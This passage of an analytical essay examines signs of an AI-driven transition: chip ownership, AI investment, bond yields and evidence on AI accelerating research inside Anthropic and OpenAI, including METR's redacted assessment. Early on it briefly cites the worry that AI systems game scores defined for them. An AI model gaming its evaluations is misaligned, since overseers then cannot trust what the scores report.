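Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that AI systems are starting to automate proof but have shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a fair answer for fields where people already know which questions they want settled, but a weaker one where choosing the question is most of the work. Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that the hard part of improving a score is defining one that AI cannot game. This is hardly a problem in mathematics,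 where a proof is either valid or not, or in software security, where researchers can run an exploit to see whether it works.

Most jobs have no such test. Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem cannot yet edit Patel's videos. The best agent still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. People also call mathematics an early sign largely because AI succeeded there, which is a selection effect.

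Mathematics is therefore a reasonable guide to fields where answers are easy to check reliably, such as making software run faster, and a poor guide to medicine, management or law. If ease of checking is what matters, the next breaks should come in fields where a computer can score an answer within minutes. A similar break in a field where experts need months to judge a result would be much better evidence of a general change than a proof of another famous theorem.

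## Following compute, investment and asset prices

Whichever field AI changes next, the models involved will run on huge numbers of chips. Even if a developer keeps a model secret, the chips, electricity and money behind it leave public traces, so outsiders can learn something about the companies where a concentrated transition would begin. A few firms own most of the world's AI compute and are adding to it very quickly, but investors in long-term bonds do not seem to expect explosive growth.

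### Estimating who owns the chips

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, named after an AI chip made by Nvidia, the largest seller of such chips. They convert another chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

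The broadest estimates start from sales. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue from AI chips by their prices to estimate the number sold, then checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell by October 2025. Company filings help show who bought them. Five American companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship chips in 2023–2025, and Epoch AI works out each company's share from its capital spending and analysts' estimates.

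Power use allows a separate check. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that to 1,400, so the capacity would run:

1,900,000,000 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 1.36 million H100s

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, because most of it by then came from newer chips that do more per watt. OpenAI also reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. If its compute grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of roughly $2 an hour each. That is a plausible rental price, so the compute and spending estimates agree fairly well.

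If a company discloses nothing, satellite images can still show how many data centres it has built and how much cooling equipment they have, which indicates how much power they can use. Images can't show which chips are inside or whether they are switched on, so the images are most useful alongside building permits and sales data.

The latest ownership shares are for the end of 2025, when buyers had taken delivery of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

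| Owner | Share of the world's AI compute |
| --- | --- |
| Google | About 25% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | About 35% |
| Meta | About 11% |
| Chinese companies | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | About 24% |

Epoch AI calculates that the five American companies, often called hyperscalers, together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The 5% figure for China comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a newer estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The newer estimate is of where chips are located, which can differ from who owns them, but 5% may be too low.

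The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration, is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share. It ranges from near 0, when there are many small owners, to 10,000, when there is only one. Google's 25% of AI compute contributes 625, and Meta's 11% contributes 121. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 35%, which adds between 410 and 680 if each has between 5% and 25%. The remaining owners add at most 140 if none has more than 5%. The total is therefore between about 1,150 and 1,560, the same as for six to nine owners of equal size. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. AI compute is below that threshold, though the trend is towards more concentration.

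These shares are almost a year old, which matters because the world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly. The stock tripled in 2025, and the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales in 2026 will add around 33 million H100-equivalents, and the chips in the table will make up less than two-fifths of the total by the end of December.

### Who uses them, and for what

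OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from hyperscalers and other cloud companies, so they barely appear in a table of chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use instead. The last column below assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, which allows about three months for new chips to be installed.

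| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of operating compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together they used about 38% of the total. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and AI for images, biology or robotics.

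A transition hidden inside the developers would depend on the part of this compute that doesn't serve customers. Based on reported figures, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. The fall in research's share is mild evidence against the idea that OpenAI is reserving compute for its own use. But its total compute more than quadrupled, so research compute would have at least doubled in a year even if research had used all of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

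Other developers disclose less. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that includes both outside customers' models and businesses' use of Gemini. The other half mixes DeepMind's research with advertising and search. Epoch AI had to rely on press reports to break down Anthropic's spending. If research takes 40–60% of compute at all five developers, their research uses 2.5 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents, or 15–23% of the world's operating total.

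The most useful missing figure is the share of "research" compute that runs AI agents to do the developers' own work, which is very different from training models. As a partial measure, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

### Converting chips into AI workers

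An analyst can estimate how many AI agents a given amount of compute could run around the clock, but most of the inputs are guesses. This example starts from OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The first two inputs come from Epoch AI, and the rest are illustrative.

| Step | Assumption | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total compute | | 1.74 million H100-equivalents |
| Research share | 50% | 870,000 |
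| Part of research that runs agents | 20% | 174,000 |
| Chips busy at any moment | 70% | 122,000 |
| Output of each H100-equivalent | 300 tokens a second | 37 million tokens a second |
| Output of each agent | 50 tokens a second | 730,000 agents |
| Weekly hours, compared with a person's | 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 | 3.1 million full-time workers |

The output of each chip is the least certain part of this estimate. It depends on the size of the model, the length of the text it has to keep in memory and how quickly users expect an answer. At 30 tokens a second, the estimate would be 73,000 agents, and at 3,000 it would be 7.3 million.

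Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate the number of AI agents from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production. They project memory shipments from 2025 to 2027, convert them into an equivalent number of Nvidia chips of one recent model, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is 33 to 171 million agents using the best current models, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, or as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

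The same hardware would run about 1.9 billion agents with the more efficient Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is up to 58 times as many. A headline number of agents therefore means little without the name of the model. It also measures only the hours agents run, not whether they do anything useful.

Demand is a further problem. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, developers would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that by the agents' working hours gives a price of very roughly tens of dollars an hour, similar to many people's wages. Companies would pay that for hundreds of millions of agents only if an agent achieved much more in an hour than a person does. Otherwise, prices would have to fall or many chips would sit idle.

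H100-equivalents also miss improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI found in November that, because of these improvements, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Someone who tracked only H100-equivalents would have missed more than half of the growth in agent capacity.

### Investment and its share of growth

*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds up US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings. This investment reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Six companies (the five hyperscalers and SpaceX) were investing at a rate of $1 trillion a year, triple the rate at the start of 2025. Oddly, investment in software has stayed on its old trend.

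The trillion overstates spending on AI. It covers the companies' investment worldwide, and Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking made up only about a third of the value of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was for warehouses and delivery. But capital spending leaves out the data centres these companies lease.

An analyst who credits this investment with GDP growth has to subtract the imported part, which workers in other countries produced. Suppose American companies spend an extra $100 billion on servers, 80% of it on imports:

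- Investment rises by $100 billion.
- Imports rise by $80 billion.
- GDP rises by $20 billion, or about 0.06% of a $31 trillion economy instead of 0.3%.

Growth depends on the change in spending, so an investment boom can raise growth only while spending is still rising. If the companies spend the same amount the next year, they add nothing to growth, and if they spend half as much, they subtract $10 billion.

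Soto and colleagues, who work at the Federal Reserve, estimate each category's contribution to growth in a quarter with a formula that is approximately:

contribution = (spending on the category ÷ GDP) × 4 × real growth over the quarter

If computers make up 1% of GDP and real spending on them rises by 10% in a quarter, they contribute 0.4 percentage points to annualised growth. Import data mix servers with household laptops, so Soto and colleagues count only a fraction of these imports, equal to capital goods' share of trade in capital and consumer goods combined. They find that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of that contribution in some quarters. They do not give a single overall figure.

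Investment firms are less cautious. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, estimated that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Klein's figures allow a rough check. If the investment's share of GDP rose from 1.3% to 2.5% in the seven quarters after 2024, and GDP grew by about 10% in current dollars, the investment added around 0.8 points a year before subtracting imports. If half of the extra equipment came from abroad, the contribution falls to about 0.4 points. Slok's figure may include software, cover a shorter period or ignore imports, so it is best treated as an upper bound.

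### Revenue, memory and electricity

Developers' revenue is better evidence than investment because it comes from customers who have decided that AI is worth paying for. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Li and Bye project that the leading developers' combined revenue will reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually. On that path, it would be roughly $130 billion a year in October 2026. No companies of this size have grown so quickly before.

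They also have few employees for their revenue. In May, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $14 million per employee and OpenAI's was $6.5 million, both higher than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the largest public companies. Epoch AI suggests that this could partly reflect productivity gains from AI. But much of the work happens in rented data centres, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so revenue per employee overstates its staff's productivity.

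Memory prices can show whether demand for AI is outpacing supply. Epoch AI reports that high-bandwidth memory accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, and that four chip designers bought over 90% of the supply by value in 2025. Soto and colleagues recommend following South Korean export prices, because two Korean companies make about 70% of the world's DRAM, or standard computer memory. Carollo and colleagues find that the price increases caused by AI have been large enough to raise headline inflation. This inflation affects even people who never use AI, although few of them would know its cause.

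Electricity prices are a less useful indicator. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, or $7.6 billion a year spread over five years, and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Even if electricity made up all of the running costs, it would be only about a tenth of the total, so developers will keep buying when power gets expensive. A local jump in prices therefore shows that the grid is short of capacity, but is weak evidence of how valuable the AI is. Fuel costs, weather and grid repairs also affect electricity bills, so an analyst should compare areas near new data centres with similar areas elsewhere.

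### Why a boom cannot settle the question

High investment shows what companies expect, and they can be wrong. In the 1990s, telecoms companies laid a lot of fibre-optic cable that stayed unused for years. A Federal Reserve note, as described by EconoTimes, compares current investment with that period but doesn't predict the same outcome. Investment in equipment and intellectual property rose by about 0.8% of GDP between 2024 and early 2026, close to its 2000 peak. The note also suggests that companies may spend heavily because they expect one winner to take most of the market. Each company could then be acting sensibly while the industry as a whole builds too much.

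So far the chips do not appear to be idle. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, whereas a glut would have lowered it. But developers pay much of that rent with investors' money, so a shortage can last only as long as investors are willing to fund it. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Revenue from customers outside the AI industry is a safer guide to demand. At about $130 billion a year, it is still small compared with $1 trillion of investment, although better advertising also pays for some of the chips.

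Whether investors have overpaid for AI doesn't show whether a transition has begun. If revenue caught up with investment and reached a trillion dollars a year, it would be just under 1% of world output, so investors could recover their money while AI remained an ordinary large industry. A transition could also happen even if investors lose money. British investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s, but railways went on to supply most of steam's contribution to growth.

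A physical limit on compute growth may eventually help distinguish a transition from a boom. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year, while the world's total has been tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and kept up that pace, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if worldwide investment in AI chips more than doubled annually. Epoch AI argues that this would be feasible only if AI were dramatically accelerating economic growth. If the two companies' compute were still quadrupling each year in the early 2030s, that would be strong evidence of a transition, but a slowdown would be compatible with any of the three hypotheses.

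### What interest rates should reveal

Bond prices reflect the expectations of people with a lot of money at stake. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so in both cases lenders can charge more.

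The Ramsey rule expresses the first half of this argument:

real interest rate = impatience + (θ × growth in consumption per person)

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and θ is 1, the real interest rate is 3% when consumption grows by 2% a year and 11% when it grows by 10% a year.

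Investors can't be sure which path the economy will take, and that weakens the signal considerably. Suppose consumption will grow either by 2% a year for 30 years, or by 2% a year for ten years and then 20% a year for the next 20. The table gives the price today of a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years, using the same impatience and θ.

| Probability of the explosive path | Price of the bond | Annual real yield |
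| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 41 cents | 3.0% |
| 10% | 37 cents | 3.3% |
| 50% | 21 cents | 5.2% |
| 90% | 5 cents | 9.9% |
| 100% | 1 cent | 15.0% |

An extra dollar is worth little to people who have become enormously rich, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from the slower-growth path. A 10% chance of explosive growth therefore raises the yield by only a third of a percentage point, which other influences could easily obscure. A 10% chance of extinction would have almost the same effect. Low yields are good evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation, but not that they have ruled it out.

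When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds had risen from around 1.5% to around 2.5% by late 2025. By the reasoning in the table, a one-point rise would correspond to a probability of about 26% if AI explained all of it. Government deficits probably explain a good part of the rise. The AI boom itself may too, because companies that borrow to build data centres push up rates whether or not AI proves transformative. In November 2026, for example, Apollo and Goldman Sachs arranged about $44 billion of debt to buy chips for SpaceX.

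Economists can partly avoid this problem by looking at the days around AI announcements, when deficits change little. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell afterwards and stayed lower for weeks. One would expect yields to rise if each release had made investors more confident of explosive growth, so perhaps the releases disappointed them. However, the sample is small and ends well before the models of 2026.

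Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a theoretical objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brought new things to buy, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save more to buy them, and interest rates could rise much less than the Ramsey rule implies.

### If the gains go to a few owners

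The simple Ramsey rule treats everyone as one average household, so it describes a concentrated transition poorly. Suppose the owners of AI companies expect their consumption to grow by 10% a year while everyone else expects no growth. With the same impatience and θ as before, the owners would be willing to borrow at any rate below 11%, and everyone else would be willing to lend at any rate above 1%. The market rate would settle between the two, depending on how much the owners could borrow. If lenders limited that borrowing, the rate could fall below the 3% of an ordinary economy. Workers who feared losing their jobs would save even more and push the rate lower.

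*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, AI takes over people's work, and each household then controls a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and lenders want a high return for giving up capital that would increase their share. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

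The two cases differ in whether ordinary savers can buy a claim on the gains. Anyone can buy shares in Google, and Anthropic's shares began trading in the autumn of 2026, so Maresca's assumption is plausible. But most households own few shares, and developers could keep the most valuable systems for themselves. Low interest rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors do not expect a broad transition, but much weaker evidence that they do not expect a concentrated one.

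### The share price falls of late 2026

Technology shares fell sharply in November, in a sell-off that spread after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Anthropic's shares also fell. By November 20, Asian chip stocks had fallen 3.4% and were heading for their worst week since March 2020, according to EconoTimes.

Even a large fall in share prices can reflect a small change in what investors expect. A simple formula values a share at next year's profit per share divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If they require 8% and expect profits to grow by 4% a year forever, a company that will earn $5 a share is worth $125 a share. If they lower their growth forecast to 2.7%, the price falls by about a quarter.

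Share prices can also fall when investors become more optimistic. If they raised the growth forecast to 5% but required a 10% return because interest rates had gone up, the same share would be worth $100. Analysts should therefore look at shares and bonds together. If AI shares and long-term real yields both fall, investors are probably losing confidence in AI. If shares fall while yields rise, the cause could be tighter credit, heavier borrowing or faster expected growth, and an analyst can't tell which from prices alone. The clearest sign that investors had begun to expect a broad transition would be if long-term real yields rose by several percentage points and stayed high for months, while profit forecasts for AI companies also rose and government borrowing didn't change enough to explain the higher yields.

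## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research inside its developers

To detect a transition concentrated inside AI developers, an observer needs to know the AI research acceleration, meaning how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps with the research. Share prices and chip counts are poor measures of how fast research is moving inside these developers. The best estimate of the acceleration comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

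### Why outsiders see so little

A developer that uses its own AI for research makes no sale by doing so and may publish nothing. National accounts value in-house research at cost, so they would not measure any rise in what it achieves. This research also involves few people. If 10,000 people did frontier AI research and AI made each of them ten times as productive, the gain would equal 90,000 extra researchers, or about 0.05% of the American workforce. The compute that developers keep for research limits how much research they can do, but doesn't show what they achieve.

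The results could still matter before any economic statistic changed. A system that could do most remote work would be available to its developer months before other companies bought it, and even longer before statisticians counted what those companies produced with it. Forethought's "silent" path depends on this delay.

### From code to capability

Claims about AI speeding up research often mix up how much code AI writes, how much time it saves staff and how fast models improve. The figures for code are the most dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

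A hypothetical laboratory shows how much of such a gain can disappear. Its researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI makes coding eight times faster and changes nothing else, so the researchers' overall speed-up is:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

The staff also need to test their ideas, and the laboratory has no extra chips for experiments. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the speed-up in research is roughly the staff's speed-up raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the increase in compute raised to the power 0.45. With no extra compute, research would go about 1.4 times as fast. Models also improve because developers train them on more chips. If better algorithms normally supply half of the improvement, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, capability improves only 1.2 times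 as fast.

| What speeds up | By how much |
| --- | --- |
| Writing code | 8 times |
| A researcher's whole job | 1.8 times |
| Finding better algorithms | 1.4 times |
| Improvement in the models | 1.2 times |

This example is somewhat pessimistic, because researchers can change how they work when code becomes easier to produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, notes that if coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, total code output in such a laboratory could never more than double. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so its staff must be able to replace some of their other work with code. If they can do so to a moderate degree, each researcher's total output in Kwa's model rises to about √8, or 2.8, times its old level. Under Greenblatt's formula, research would then be about 1.8 times as fast.

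But more code may not mean more useful code. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that would lower Kwa's estimate of each researcher's output to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams everything a project depends on. One reader of Kwa's note described testing many more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

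Estimates of time saved have their own problems. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends surveying staff who understand exactly which kind of speed-up the question means, even if they are less representative. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, it asked how much more value they created, because someone can use AI to save weeks on a task that was hardly worth doing.

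Randomised experiments would be better than surveys, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) found that its newer experiment was missing heavy AI users and the tasks where people expected AI to help most, so its estimate is probably a lower bound. The problem will get worse as fewer programmers agree to work without AI.

OpenAI's figures need the same care. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents do three days' work for each day its researchers do. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as its counts of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) divided its measures into inputs (such as agent use), research activity, and outputs. Of the output measures,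 only an index of the models' capabilities tracks what the research is meant to achieve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also focuses on capability. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

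The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year in the first period and 19 in the second, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.9. The comparison assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down.

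| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 presumably exaggerates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to Anthropic. An acceleration of 1.9 means about 23 months of progress in a year, compared with about 17 months at 1.4.

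METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level on the main estimate, or 1.3 times on the lower one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

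AP (2026) simplified METR's judgement when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link between those tasks and wider ability uncertain.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the doubling to estimate how much AI has sped up research staff. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If staff and experimental compute matter about equally, AI must have sped up the staff by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks the speedup may now be around ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

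That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have misjudged their own speed-ups before. The calculation also depends heavily on how much faster capability is assumed to be improving. If it is improving only 1.4 times as fast, the same reasoning implies a staff speed-up of about three, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to Kwa's estimate from the code figures, so the lower reading deserves more attention than it has had.

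### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, and described the aim as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen, but not key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can't check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Nor can they check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague reviewed that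 person's work.

Publishing all the evidence might not settle the question, since METR says that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are also uncertain. But outside experts could at least test those interpretations against each other. A benchmark trend and METR's word are good reason to take the acceleration seriously, but they are a weak basis for choosing between 1.4 and 1.9.

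METR has also criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which concluded that AI was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, its questions were coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

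In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was a speedup just below twofold and it called exceeding twofold "plausible" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

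Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, observed or expected, that AI could plausibly explain. In April, Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short" of a doubling. In early November, it wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, whereas Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that it had already met it. The date a company announces crossing a threshold therefore depends partly on its own judgement, so an analyst should also ask for the underlying estimates.

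### Choosing what to research

Continued acceleration may depend on how well AI can choose experiments, not just run them. Anthropic gives every new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The goal and the scoring method are fixed in advance, so the test measures how well a model runs experiments rather than how well it chooses them.

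To test its models' research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction and asked the models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. But the choice of moments favoured the models. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, that copy of Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

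METR also found in November that models showed weak judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are compatible with the progress in Anthropic's test, because a researcher choosing the next step in an investigation already has a goal, whereas the designer of an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring. AI research needs both skills, but Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, research could speed up a great deal while people still chose its direction.

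### Task lengths and their limits

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Understanding AI gives 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The time horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four.

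To calculate a time horizon, METR gives a model many tasks that people have also done, then fits a curve relating its success rate to the time people needed. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. A model with even odds on 12-hour tasks then has odds of 2 to 1 on 6-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on 3-hour tasks. Its horizon is 12 hours at a 50% success rate but 3 hours at 80%, so a quoted horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

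METR's time-horizon estimates have become much less precise as models have improved, because its original task set contained few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than a year. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

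A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range.

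In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is becoming more difficult, and they updated the method with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Such tasks are expensive to build because they require paying people to complete them, and a model may outgrow a test before researchers can make the next one. A flat score near the top of a benchmark therefore doesn't show that progress has slowed.

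Horizons measured from actual work are far shorter than those extrapolated from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a benchmark extrapolation, which puts the best horizon at 80% reliability at 26.7 hours in September, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The horizons in the internal data are about 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter. Some of the gap may come from requests that no agent could have completed, because the instructions were wrong or information was missing. Even so, a gap this large is strong evidence against inferring job automation directly from benchmark horizons. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, which has released less of this kind of data.

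Agents inside OpenAI are still improving quickly. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

### Unreleased models and what companies could disclose

Public tests mostly cover released models, but the best models may be unreleased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones. Wildeford adds that the companies run their models with perhaps 10,000 times as much compute as the public can use, so even a released model can achieve more inside the company.

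Data on internal models already changes the estimate for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the estimated acceleration was about 1.7 times before METR's data on newer internal models raised it to 1.9. From released models alone, an observer could also argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

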